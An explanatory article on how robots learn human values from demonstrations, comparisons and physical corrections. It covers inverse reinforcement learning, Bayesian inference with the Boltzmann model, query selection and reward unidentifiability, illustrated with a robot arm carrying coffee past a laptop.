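# How robots learn human values from feedback, and when the learned model can be trusted

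## What does it mean for a robot to learn someone's values?

In value learning, a robot tries to infer what a person wants from evidence that person gives, such as a demonstration of the task, a choice between two motions, a spoken correction, or a push on the arm. The robot stores what it learns as a value model and plans motions that score well under it. The value model is usually a reward function, which gives each state or action a numerical score for how good it is, or a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Some researchers use a cost function instead, which is a reward function with the sign reversed.

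### A cup, a table and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee across a table, and an open laptop sits in the way. The owner wants the coffee soon and without spills, and especially wants it kept away from the laptop. Roboticists have used similar tasks for years. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, had ten people push a physical seven-jointed arm to keep its cup away from a laptop. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) used a physical six-jointed arm and simulated people for a similar task. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulated a scene with a coffee cup, a laptop and a bystander.

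The example is enough to fix the vocabulary. The *state* is the condition of the scene at one moment: the angles of the joints, the position and tilt of the cup, the place of the laptop. An *action* is a command to the motors, which takes the arm to a new state. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as the cup's distance from the laptop. The simplest reward function gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

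R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s)

Here s is the state, φ(s) (phi) is the list of feature values in that state, and w is the list of weights. Adding R(s) over every step of a path gives the path's total reward, which equals the sum of each weight times that feature's total for the path. The table below shows this calculation for three paths, with invented numbers.

| Feature, summed over the path | Owner's weight | Learned weight | Straight over the laptop | Slow detour | Fast detour |
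|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (1 per step) | −1 | −1 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| Tilt (0 when upright, 1 when spilling) | −4 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Laptop (1 directly above it, 0 well clear) | −6 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total reward, owner's weights** | | | −30 | −16 | −19 |
| **Total reward, learned weights** | | | −15 | −16 | −19 |

The owner would pick the slow detour. The robot has two of the three weights exactly right, but it gives the laptop too little weight, so it goes straight across. Its *regret* is how much worse its policy scores than the best possible policy under the owner's true reward function: −16 − (−30) = 14. The learned weights affect regret only through the path the robot takes.

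The size of the error in the weights is a poor guide to the regret, because the same error can cause regret on one table and none on another. If the robot had learned −2 for the laptop, still only a third of the owner's figure, the straight path would score −18 and the robot would take the slow detour, with no regret. If more clutter on the table then added ten steps to each detour, the owner would still prefer the slow detour, which would score −26, but the robot would take the straight path over the laptop, with a regret of 4.

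### Why learn a reward instead of copying actions

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is to infer from an agent's behaviour a reward function that the agent is assumed to pursue. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Russell described all the reward functions that would make a given policy optimal. There are many, so their three algorithms for choosing one needed a rule of thumb.

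Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a way of teaching. They noted that engineers spend a long time adjusting reward functions by hand, and though both were competent drivers, they doubted that they could write down a reward function for driving well. Most earlier methods avoided the problem by copying the demonstrator, learning directly which action the demonstrator takes in each state. Copying a path fails on a highway because the traffic is different each time, and it would fail on the table as soon as somebody moved the laptop. A reward function that penalises closeness to the laptop still applies after the move, and the robot can use it to plan a new path.

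Their algorithm works with the feature totals that a policy produces on average, with later steps counting for less. It looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list and repeats. It stops when no choice of weights separates the demonstrator from the whole list by more than a small amount ε. At that point one of the policies, or a random mixture of them, has feature totals μ(π) within ε of the demonstrator's totals μ(E). Since the value of a policy is just weights times totals,

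|w · μ(π) − w · μ(E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(E)‖ ≤ ε

for any weights w whose length is at most 1. The true weights are among these, so the robot performs about as well as the demonstrator even if it never finds out what the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng are explicit that their method may not recover them.

This result is strong but has limits. It compares the robot with the demonstrator, whereas regret compares it with the best possible policy, so a robot that matches a clumsy demonstrator still has regret. The true reward must also be a weighted sum of the listed features, or close to one, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to whatever the list leaves out. Finally, unlike a robot that merely copies, this robot must be able to compute a good policy from a reward function.

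The 2004 evidence came entirely from simulation. On a 128-by-128 grid, with computer-generated demonstrations from an optimal policy, the method needed far fewer demonstrations than three copying methods. In a driving simulator, one of the two authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learned policies reproduced all five. One style, called "nasty", consisted of hitting as many cars as possible. Its learned weight on collisions was +0.234, against −0.077 for the "nice" style. Later researchers have kept the linear reward but trusted the teacher less. In 2026, for example, Merker and colleagues start from demonstrations in which the person attended to some features and neglected others.

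### What "values" means here

In most of this research, a person's values are the relative importance of the goals in one task. The method itself does not involve morality, as the nasty driver example suggests. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, study a team that searches buildings for threats, where the human's values are two weights, one on avoiding injury and one on saving time. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, also use several goals that differ in importance. The coffee owner has values in this same sense, and they fit in one column of the table.

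Psychologists and many social roboticists mean something wider by "values". *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values as socially desirable concepts that people use to represent and discuss their goals. The paper's own examples include individual autonomy and social connectedness. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) notes that competing frameworks share no unified definition. The two usages differ enough to affect which papers a literature review includes. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) defined aligned behaviour as behaviour that people find acceptable by their moral or social values. It excluded papers that discuss alignment only as physically coordinated action, a usage it found common in human-robot interaction.

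Some recent work tries to join the two. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each named human value its own reward function, so each pair of state and action gets one score per value. The meaning of each value comes from judging which of two trajectories accords with it better. *RobotValues* (2026) tests vision-language models, AI systems that take in images and text, on household scenes where values conflict. The models favoured safety over privacy by default, and prompting them to put another value first often failed to change their choice. The test used pictures and written options, so it shows which actions the models select but gives little evidence of how a robot arm would move.

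This narrow meaning limits what the results can show. A robot's learning how far to stay from a laptop is no evidence about whether it would respect its owner's privacy, because privacy was never one of its features. A designer usually picks the features and can miss ordinary ones. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who keeps pushing the robot's arm down because they want cups carried close to the table. The robot has no feature for height above the table, so it cannot represent this preference.

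Experimenters can't look up a participant's true weights, so they often assign them. Losey and colleagues chose the "true" objective themselves, showed participants the motion they were supposed to want, and asked them to correct the arm towards it. Merker and colleagues told their twelve participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the human. This is a reasonable way to measure regret, but the robot in such a study recovers the objective the participant was given. The participant's own values might be vaguer, or might not be a weighted sum of four features.

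### Prediction, regret and trust

"The robot learned the person's values" can mean that the value model predicts the person's choices, that acting on the model gives low regret, or that the person trusts the robot, meaning they are willing to rely on it. People often confuse these, but each can be true without the others.

To test prediction, researchers show the model pairs of options that a person has judged and count how often it prefers the same one. Most models assume that people choose better options with exponentially higher probability, which is called the Boltzmann model. The learned weights in the table rank the slow detour above the fast one, as the owner does, and they match the owner's ranking for any other pair of paths that stays clear of the laptop. A robot with these weights would get a perfect score on a test made of such pairs, then carry coffee over the laptop. A robot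 can also choose the right path even though its model makes wrong predictions. With a weight of −2 on the laptop, the robot has zero regret, but its model wrongly predicts that the owner would prefer the straight path (−18) to the fast detour (−19). Planning depends on which path ranks highest, so a mistake further down the ranking may not matter until the top path is blocked.

In their second study on the physical arm, Losey and colleagues separately recorded how closely the learned weights matched the assigned ones, the regret of the path that the final weights would produce, the regret of the path the arm actually took, and the participants' ratings. The two regrets differ because the arm had already travelled part of the way before it learned anything.

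Feeling understood by a robot seems to be separate from being able to predict it. In the first study, participants compared the learning arm with one that yielded to a push and then returned to its old path. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the robot understood them at 5.10 for the learning arm and 1.70 for the other. They rated how easily they could anticipate its response at 4.70 for the learning arm and 4.90 for the other. With ten participants, all from technical backgrounds, the study could have missed a small difference in the second rating.

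A person's trust in a robot may not depend on whether they share the same weights. Bhat and colleagues simulated both a robot and the human it advised. When threats were rare, the simulated human's trust stayed high even though the two had different weights. When both were extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though their weights agreed. The robot maximised the reward it expected, while the simulated human judged each piece of advice by its outcome, and caution usually looks like wasted time when no threat appears. These results follow from a trust model that the researchers wrote, so they show only that trust can diverge from agreement in weights.

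### What a physical body changes

All of this also applies to a program that recommends films, but a robot arm makes the learning harder in several ways. First, there is usually less evidence to learn from. Abbeel and Ng could draw as many as 100,000 demonstrations on their simulated grid, while participants in Losey and colleagues' first study attempted each task twice with each version of the arm, for 15 seconds each time.

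Teaching a robot arm by hand is also tiring. Merker and colleagues compared workload questionnaires from twelve people who had answered on-screen choices and twelve others who had physically guided a robot. Physical demand averaged 31.7 for guiding and 3.8 for the choices. Overall workload was also higher for guiding, at 24.2 against 17.4, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in groups this small.

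Physical feedback is also hard to interpret because one push can change several features at once. Someone who pushes the robot's arm down to bring the cup nearer the table may also tilt the cup, and the robot has to decide whether the tilt was intended. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who tended to pull the arm towards themselves while trying to lower it. The simulated person had to correct the robot during 5.24 timesteps on average when it updated every feature's weight after each push, compared with 3.56 when it updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most.

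A robot can also cause damage while it learns. In a simulator, it can learn that collisions are bad by colliding and then resetting, but a real robot can't undo spilling coffee into a keyboard. The motions most informative about the laptop are the ones that bring the cup near it, which nobody wants to run on real hardware. Merker and colleagues therefore showed people simulated renderings of the choices, reasoning that executing arbitrary motions is unsafe without a safety filter. With a filter, people would see only acceptable behaviour, and they warn that reward models calibrated on such data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject. When they moved to a physical arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, they still did the reward learning offline, on trajectories from a simulated copy of the room. This avoids damaging the kitchen, but it relies on the copy being accurate and on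 people judging a knife on a screen much as they would judge one moving towards them.

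## How does a robot infer values from what people do?

Suppose the coffee owner once guides the robot's arm around the laptop instead of over it. She may want to protect the laptop, or she may not care about it and just happened to take the longer way. *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, allows for both explanations. The robot assigns a probability to each candidate reward function and adjusts those probabilities as evidence comes in.

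### From one detour to a probability

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the method in a standard form. The robot begins with a *prior*, P(R), which is how probable it takes each reward function R to be before it has seen anything. It then needs a *likelihood*, the probability that a person with reward function R would do what the owner did. The Boltzmann model supplies one:

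P(ξ | R) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ′))

Here ξ (xi) is the path the person chose and R(ξ) is its total reward. The sum runs over every path ξ′ she could have chosen, and β is the rationality coefficient. The robot multiplies the likelihood by the prior and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. This gives the *posterior*, P(R | ξ), which the robot uses to plan its own path.

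In a simple case, the robot considers two hypotheses about the owner, who chooses between two paths. If she wants to protect the laptop, the detour has a reward of −2 and the straight path −5. If she is indifferent to the laptop, the detour has a reward of −3 and the straight path −1. At β = 1, an owner who wants to protect the laptop takes the detour with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁵) = 0.95, and an indifferent owner takes it with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻¹) = 0.12. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, observing one detour raises the probability of "protect" to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or about 0.89.

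| | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a detour if she wants to protect the laptop | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Chance of a detour if she is indifferent | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "protect" after one detour | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Probability of "protect" after one detour and one straight path | 0.30 | 0.49 |

The owner did the same thing in both columns. Only β differs, which is an assumption about how reliably she picks the path she prefers. At β = 0.2 the robot expects her to take the worse path quite often, so one detour is weak evidence. It would need to see five in a row before it was surer than the β = 1 robot is after one. At β = 0 her behaviour would carry no information. At very high β each choice becomes a hard constraint, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, and the robot rules out any reward function under which her path was not the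 best.

A robot with a high β learns quickly but is also sensitive to slips. If the owner later takes the straight path once, perhaps because she was distracted, the β = 1 robot's belief drops from 0.89 to 0.30, while the β = 0.2 robot's belief drops only from 0.62 to 0.49. The value of β also depends on the units of reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Trinh and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the vector of weights to have length 1.

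The robot in Trinh and colleagues' experiments follows the best policy for the most probable reward function in its posterior. With a probability of 0.49 that the owner cares about the laptop, that robot would treat the owner as indifferent and go straight over it. A robot that minimises its average penalty over both hypotheses would take the detour instead, because wrongly crossing the laptop carries a larger penalty than a needless detour. The expected penalty is 2.5 for the detour and 3.0 for going straight.

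The Boltzmann model is popular partly because it is convenient, but it also has some justification. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the distribution that assumes the least about a person beyond the fact that her choices come, on average, within some distance of the best available. A larger distance corresponds to a lower β. In practice, the calculation is the harder problem. For a real robot arm, the possible weights form a continuous range and there are far too many possible paths to list, so Trinh and colleagues draw random samples from the posterior, and other researchers approximate the sum in the denominator.

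### Demonstrations and comparisons

The owner in the example chose between only two paths. In a real demonstration, a person chooses one path out of all those the arm could follow, so the choice can rule out many more reward functions. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this on a small grid with a rug, where the reward has weights for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns that walking on the rug is bad but learns nothing about the goal. A demonstration of the same path also shows that reaching the goal is good, because the person passed over all the paths that stop short of it.

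However, people often find it too difficult to give demonstrations by operating a robot arm with many joints, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. Even when they can, they may not act the way they want the robot to act. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

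In a pairwise comparison, the robot shows two paths, A and B, and the person picks one. With only two options, the Boltzmann model becomes the *Bradley-Terry formula*, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

Answering takes little effort, but each answer carries at most one bit of information. The robot also can't tell from the answer whether both paths are excellent or both are dreadful, because the right-hand side depends only on the difference in their rewards.

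Ratings are one way around this. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, have people label single motions with ratings such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Their method takes one motion from each class, ranks the three by predicted reward, and adjusts the reward model until the ranks match the labels. On simulated walking robots, it matched or beat earlier rating and comparison methods, with both human and generated ratings. In a study with human raters on two simulated tasks, it beat an earlier rating method, although results varied a lot between participants. The participants reported a low mental workload. The paper also proves that the method keeps exactly those reward functions that are consistent with the ratings. The proof assumes that people never mislabel a motion, a much stronger assumption than the Boltzmann model's.

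It makes sense to combine demonstrations, which carry a lot of information but are imprecise, with comparisons, which are easy to give but narrow. Bıyık and colleagues use demonstrations to form the robot's first probabilities over the weights, then refine these with comparisons. They prove that this order gains the most information under their model. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated learner choose which type of feedback to ask for next, it also chose demonstrations first and then comparisons. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan and colleagues (2019) tested an earlier version of the combination on a physical Fetch robot with 15 participants. They report that it handled poor demonstrations better than learning from demonstrations alone, and needed less searching than learning from comparisons alone.

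### Questions the robot selects

If each answer gives at most one bit of information, it matters which questions the robot asks. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) had the robot construct its own pairs of trajectories. The robot can't know the answer in advance, so it picks the pair whose less helpful answer would remove the most probability from its set of possible reward functions. In a driving simulator, the robot learned the desired reward faster with these questions than with ones it did not select or construct this way. The paper also reports a study with human participants.

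The rule can give its best score to a question that teaches the robot nothing. If the two paths are identical, the Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a probability of one half under every reward function, so either answer "removes" half the volume, the most the rule allows. Real robots don't usually ask about identical paths, but *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, notes that volume removal often produces very similar trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that has narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. To split the range in half, it asks whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1, but she can't tell the difference.

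*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) and Bıyık and colleagues replace volume with *information gain*, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's reward function. That remaining uncertainty comes from the person's own indecision, so a question she can only guess at gives the robot almost no information. In the coffee example, asking the owner to choose between the detour and the straight path gains about 0.6 bits at β = 1 but only 0.04 bits at β = 0.2. Bıyık and colleagues also assign a penalty to each question, so the robot stops asking when the expected benefit no longer justifies the person's time.

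A robot can also learn more from each question by letting the person answer "about equal", which *APReL* supports, or by asking which feature mattered most to the choice. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), asking about the feature made learning much faster across 20 simulated sets of weights.

The robot may not need to know the weights precisely. On the uncluttered table, laptop weights of −2 and −6 led to the same path, so asking the owner which is right would waste their time. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing questions that distinguish between reward functions only when they lead to different behaviour. It reports better results than ordinary information gain on a synthetic problem, an assistive-robotics environment and a language task. However, this approach depends on knowing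 where the robot will work, because −2 and −6 led to different paths once the table was cluttered.

### How a push changes the weights

To compare two motions, a person has to stop and watch them, but they can push the robot whenever they choose while it works. Most robot arms ignore what a push might mean. Under *impedance control*, the most common scheme, the arm behaves as if a spring held it to its planned path. The non-learning arm in Losey and colleagues' first study worked this way. In 2017, Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey and their co-authors proposed that the arm should treat a push as evidence that its reward function is wrong.

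Ideally, the robot would keep a full posterior over the weights and consider every way the rest of the task might go. That takes too long to compute while someone is holding the arm, so Losey and colleagues have the robot keep only a single best estimate of the weights and plan whole paths. This shortcut seems to worsen performance only slightly in simple cases. In a simulation of a point moving in a plane, where the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, normalised regret was 0.62 with the shortcut and 0.55 with a more complete solution.

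The robot first has to work out what path the person would have liked. A push acts on the arm at one moment, but the person presumably doesn't want a path with a single kink in it. The robot therefore spreads the push along its planned path ξ_r to get an *intended trajectory* ξ_h:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μ A⁻¹ U_h

U_h is the force of the push, set to zero at every moment except the present one, and μ controls how far the path bends. The matrix A ties each point on the path to its neighbours and keeps the two ends fixed. For example, suppose the path has five points and the person pushes the middle one 10 centimetres sideways. With the version of A that Losey and colleagues use, the points on either side move 5 centimetres and the first and last don't move.

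The robot then assumes that the person prefers the bent path to the original, in roughly the Boltzmann sense but with a penalty for effort, since nobody wants to push harder than necessary. After some approximation, this leads to a short rule for the weights:

w_new = w_old + α (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

Φ is the list of feature totals for a path, and α sets the step size. The weight on a feature goes up if the intended path has more of that feature than the planned one, and down if it has less.

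In the coffee example, the robot starts with a laptop weight of −1 and takes a path straight across, with totals of 3 for the laptop and 0.5 for tilt. The owner pushes the arm sideways and accidentally tips the cup. Suppose the intended path has totals of 1 for the laptop and 1.5 for tilt, and α is 0.5. The weight on time stays fixed, as the weight on path length did in Losey and colleagues' simulations. The laptop weight goes from −1 to −2, which is enough to put the robot on the slow detour. But the tilt weight also changes, from −4 to −3.5, so the robot now penalizes tilt a little less. If further accidents raised that weight above −2, the robot would take the fast detour, on which the coffee spills.

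Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that each push is about one feature. In principle, the robot works out how the best path would change if each weight changed on its own, then picks the weight whose effect looks most like the push. That is also slow to compute, so in practice the robot updates only the weight of the feature whose total changed most. Here the laptop total changed by 2 and the tilt total by 1, so the laptop weight becomes −2 and the tilt weight stays at −4. The person can still correct the tilt with a later push. The features need comparable scales, because otherwise the choice of units would determine which total changed most.

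After each update, the robot replans from the start of the task, even though the arm has already moved, so that the person still feels some resistance. If it always replanned from the arm's current position, the arm would never resist, and the person couldn't feel whether the robot had learned what they wanted.

Learning a reward function also lets one push affect the rest of the task. If someone pushes the cup lower over one table, the robot will carry it lower over the next. In another simulation, the robot learned to avoid a laptop after four corrections. A robot that only adjusted its path, without learning any weights, needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

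### Two studies on a physical arm

Losey and colleagues tested both ideas with people. In the first study, the ten participants already mentioned used the learning arm and one with ordinary impedance control, in varying order. In each of three tasks, the arm carried a cup but started with one wrong weight, which made it let the cup tip, carry it too high, or take it over a laptop. With the learning arm, participants pushed with less force and for less time, and the path came closer to the one the researchers had assigned (p < 0.0001 for each). On seven-point scales, where higher was better, the learning arm scored 5.10 against 1.25 for how little correcting it needed and 4.80 against 1.80 for collaboration. This is good evidence that learning from a push works better than ignoring it. But only one weight needed learning in each task, so the study couldn't show what happens when a push changes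 something by accident.

The second study did test that, with twelve people teaching the arm under both update rules. In one task only the weight on height was wrong, and in the other the weight on cup angle was wrong too. When both were wrong, updating one feature at a time gave final weights closer to the assigned ones and lower regret for the path those weights would produce. When only height was wrong, updating one feature at a time protected the weight on cup angle, which had been right from the beginning, but the arm ended up with a worse height than when it updated everything at once.

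In both tasks the one-feature rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants said they had less to undo. But it did not significantly reduce how long or how hard they pushed, and overall there was no significant difference in the regret of the path the arm took. In such a short task, any benefit was mostly in the weights the robot would carry into the next task. Participants knew which rule the robot was using, which may have influenced their ratings. Both studies used only two or three features, which the researchers chose because they were easy to understand, so it isn't clear how well the rule would work with twenty.

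Updating after each push separately can also go wrong when one push makes sense only together with the next. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-armed robot holding a bag of groceries. A person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm away from an obstacle moves it closer to the other arm, so a robot that considers that push alone learns that the person wants the bag squeezed. Li and colleagues instead evaluate the whole series of pushes together. A reward function becomes more probable if the path after each push scores well under it, and less probable if it would make some of the pushes unnecessary. In tests with people, both in an online navigation task and in person on a robot, this method did better than treating pushes separately or looking only at the final path.

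### All feedback as choice

The same formula applies to demonstrations, comparisons and pushes. Jeon and colleagues argue that this is because nearly all feedback can be read as a *reward-rational choice*. To interpret a new kind of feedback, a researcher must specify what options the person was choosing from and what robot behaviour each option stands for. Jeon and colleagues call the link from options to behaviour the *grounding*. The Boltzmann model then gives the likelihood of the person's choice, where each option's reward is the average reward of the behaviour it stands for.

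| Feedback | Options the person is assumed to have | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the arm could follow | That path |
| Comparison | The two paths on show | That path |
| Push | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent by that push |
| Switching the robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Spoken instruction | Every instruction she might have given | All the paths that fit the instruction |
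| State of the room | Every state the room could be in | The past human actions that would have led to it |

Considering what else a person could have done is most useful for feedback that doesn't look like a choice. A person who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so she presumably preferred that it stop. An untrodden carpet beside a worn path suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet. Considering the alternatives also helps a robot interpret language. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by not moving at all, but a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so.

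Treating all feedback as choices also makes it simple to combine. The robot multiplies the likelihoods of all the demonstrations, answers and pushes it has received, using a separate β for each type. This assumes that, given the person's reward function, each piece of feedback is independent of the others. That assumption fails in the grocery bag example. Jeon and colleagues add that the type of feedback is itself a choice. Someone who switches the robot off when she could have nudged it may be telling it that a nudge wouldn't have been enough.

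The inference is weakest in its assumption about which options the person had, because the robot usually can't observe them. The person with the grocery bag couldn't push both arms at once, and a robot that assumes she could will draw the wrong conclusion from what she did. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model of the person, the robot could end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. The robot can also draw wrong conclusions when no reward function available to it can explain the feedback, or when people choose their actions in order to teach.

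### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

The one-feature rule guesses which part of a push was intentional, but a different kind of feedback can remove some of the need to guess. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects around until the motion becomes acceptable. If the person drags the arm away from a laptop, that also changes the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from the edge of the table. Moving the laptop instead leaves all of these unchanged, so the robot can conclude that the laptop was the problem. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the person is choosing between two scenes in which the robot makes the same motion.

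The method learns a new feature, such as "too close to the laptop", instead of a weight for a feature the robot already has. It learns from *traces*, sequences that run from a bad situation to an acceptable one. Ngui and colleagues collect these in extended reality, where a virtual arm can hover over a virtual laptop without risk. In their hardest test of ambiguity, an irrelevant cup stood next to the laptop that the arm should avoid. When the arm moved away in the traces, none of the models learned that only the laptop was to be avoided. When the laptop moved away instead, one model learned something close to the correct feature. That model was given hand-built descriptions of where each object stood relative to the robot's gripper. Two others, which had to learn such relations themselves, marked too wide an area as bad.

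Editing the scene complements pushing the arm but can't replace it, because moving a laptop can't show that the arm is going too fast. Moving one object can also change its distance to several others, so on a crowded table it may remain unclear which distance matters. The evidence is still thin because the researchers generated all the traces themselves and haven't yet studied whether people would choose to correct the scene when they could just push the arm.

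## Can behaviour show what someone values?

Suppose the robot has watched the coffee's owner for years and can predict every path she would choose. It still might not have learned what she values, because many different reward functions lead to the same choices. Researchers call this problem *unidentifiability*, and more data of the same sort can't solve it. It doesn't always affect what the robot does, but it can lead the robot to carry the cup over the laptop.

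### Different rewards, the same path

The simplest case is a change of units. If the robot doubles all three of the owner's weights, the paths score −60, −32 and −38, and the slow detour still wins. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that a constant bonus in every state doesn't change the best choice either, because the person collects it whatever they do. This is true of tasks that run indefinitely, like the ones they study, but not of a task that ends. With the original weights, if the robot loses two extra points per step until it delivers the coffee, the slow detour drops to −44 and the fast detour, at −41, becomes the best path.

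A less obvious case comes from *reward shaping*, in which engineers add bonuses to help a learning program along. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that some bonuses never change the best policy. The designer gives each state an arbitrary number h(s), called its *potential*, and pays the robot for changes in potential:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

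Here the reward is for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The coffee example doesn't discount, so γ is 1. If h is 10 above the laptop and 0 everywhere else, the robot gains 10 points when the cup enters the space above the laptop and loses 10 when it leaves, so the straight path still totals −30. Someone who saw only the 10-point gain might think the owner likes having cups above her laptop. Ng and colleagues also showed that any change to the reward other than rescaling or a potential-based bonus may make the robot act worse, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

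Features that always vary together cause more trouble. Suppose the laptop covers the right half of the table, so the cup is above the laptop exactly when it is on the right. "Avoid the laptop" and "keep left" then give every path the same score. Watching the owner for longer doesn't help. Both hypotheses assign the same likelihood to everything she does, so Bayesian IRL leaves their relative probability wherever the prior put it. Then she moves the laptop to the left half, under the slow detour:

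| Learned weights | Straight, before | Slow detour, before | Straight, after | Slow detour, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop −6, right side 0 (the owner's) | −30 | −16 | −12 | −34 |
| Laptop 0, right side −6 ("keep left") | −30 | −16 | −30 | −16 |
| Laptop −3, right side −3 | −30 | −16 | −21 | −25 |

The "keep left" robot still takes the detour, which now passes over the laptop, and its regret rises from 0 to 22. The robot that split the weight evenly does no worse for it this time.

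### Which ambiguity is harmless

The potential-based bonus and the "keep left" rule both misdescribe the owner, but only "keep left" can change what the robot does. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turn this difference into a test. Ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if every reward function that fits the data would give an acceptable result in the intended use. For example, a robot that only has to find the best path across one unchanging table passes as long as every reward function that fits the data has the same best path as the true one.

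They then worked out what each source of evidence cannot determine, even with unlimited data. "Noisy" here means that people make errors exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts, with a known β.

| Unlimited evidence from one environment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Every best action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy choices of action in every state | Potential-based bonuses, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
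| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | Potential-based bonuses that treat all starting states alike, and rewards for moves the robot can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of paths | Only rewards for impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of pieces of paths | At least the scale, and in some environments everything but the order and sign of the rewards |

A robot can learn more from the comparisons of someone who sometimes makes mistakes than from those of someone who never does. Under the Boltzmann model, people choose the worse of two paths more often when the rewards are close, so the error rate shows how much better one path is. Error-free answers show only which path is better. That isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain, because a robot that knows a spill is worse than a detour still can't tell whether saving four steps is worth a 1% chance of a spill. Skalse and colleagues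 point out that the advantage of learning from mistakes depends heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form, and that real data sets are always finite.

For most of these sources, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the robot only needs the best policy in the environment where it learned. It can become harmful when the robot moves to a different environment. Suppose a fast turn near the laptop spills the coffee one time in ten in a simulator, and demonstrations there fix the turn's average reward at −5. A reward of 0 for a clean turn and −50 for a spill fits this average, but so does −10 for a clean turn and +40 for a spill. If the real arm spills half the time, the turn's average reward is −25 under the first reward function and +15 under the second.

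Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Wherever an action has different effects in the two environments, we can choose any average reward for it in the new environment and find a reward function that gives that average and still fits the old data. The proof needs rewards that depend on an action's outcome. A reward that depends only on the current state, like the weighted sum in the coffee example, avoids this problem but has others, as the moved laptop shows.

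### Learning in more than one environment

The robot made its mistake because the laptop was moved. If it had first watched the owner carry coffee with the laptop on each side, it could have told "avoid the laptop" from "keep left", which would have prevented the mistake. Amin and Singh call ambiguity *experimental* if another environment could resolve it, and *representational* if none could, as with the choice of units. They prove that a learner who can freely choose how actions lead from one state to another can eliminate all the experimental ambiguity, and that the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically.

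Experiments still cannot determine the reward's scale or the constant added to it, and they cannot rule out a reward of zero everywhere. An agent with that reward has no reason to prefer any action, so any behaviour is consistent with it. Potential-based bonuses no longer cause ambiguity, because Amin and Singh attach rewards to states instead of moves.

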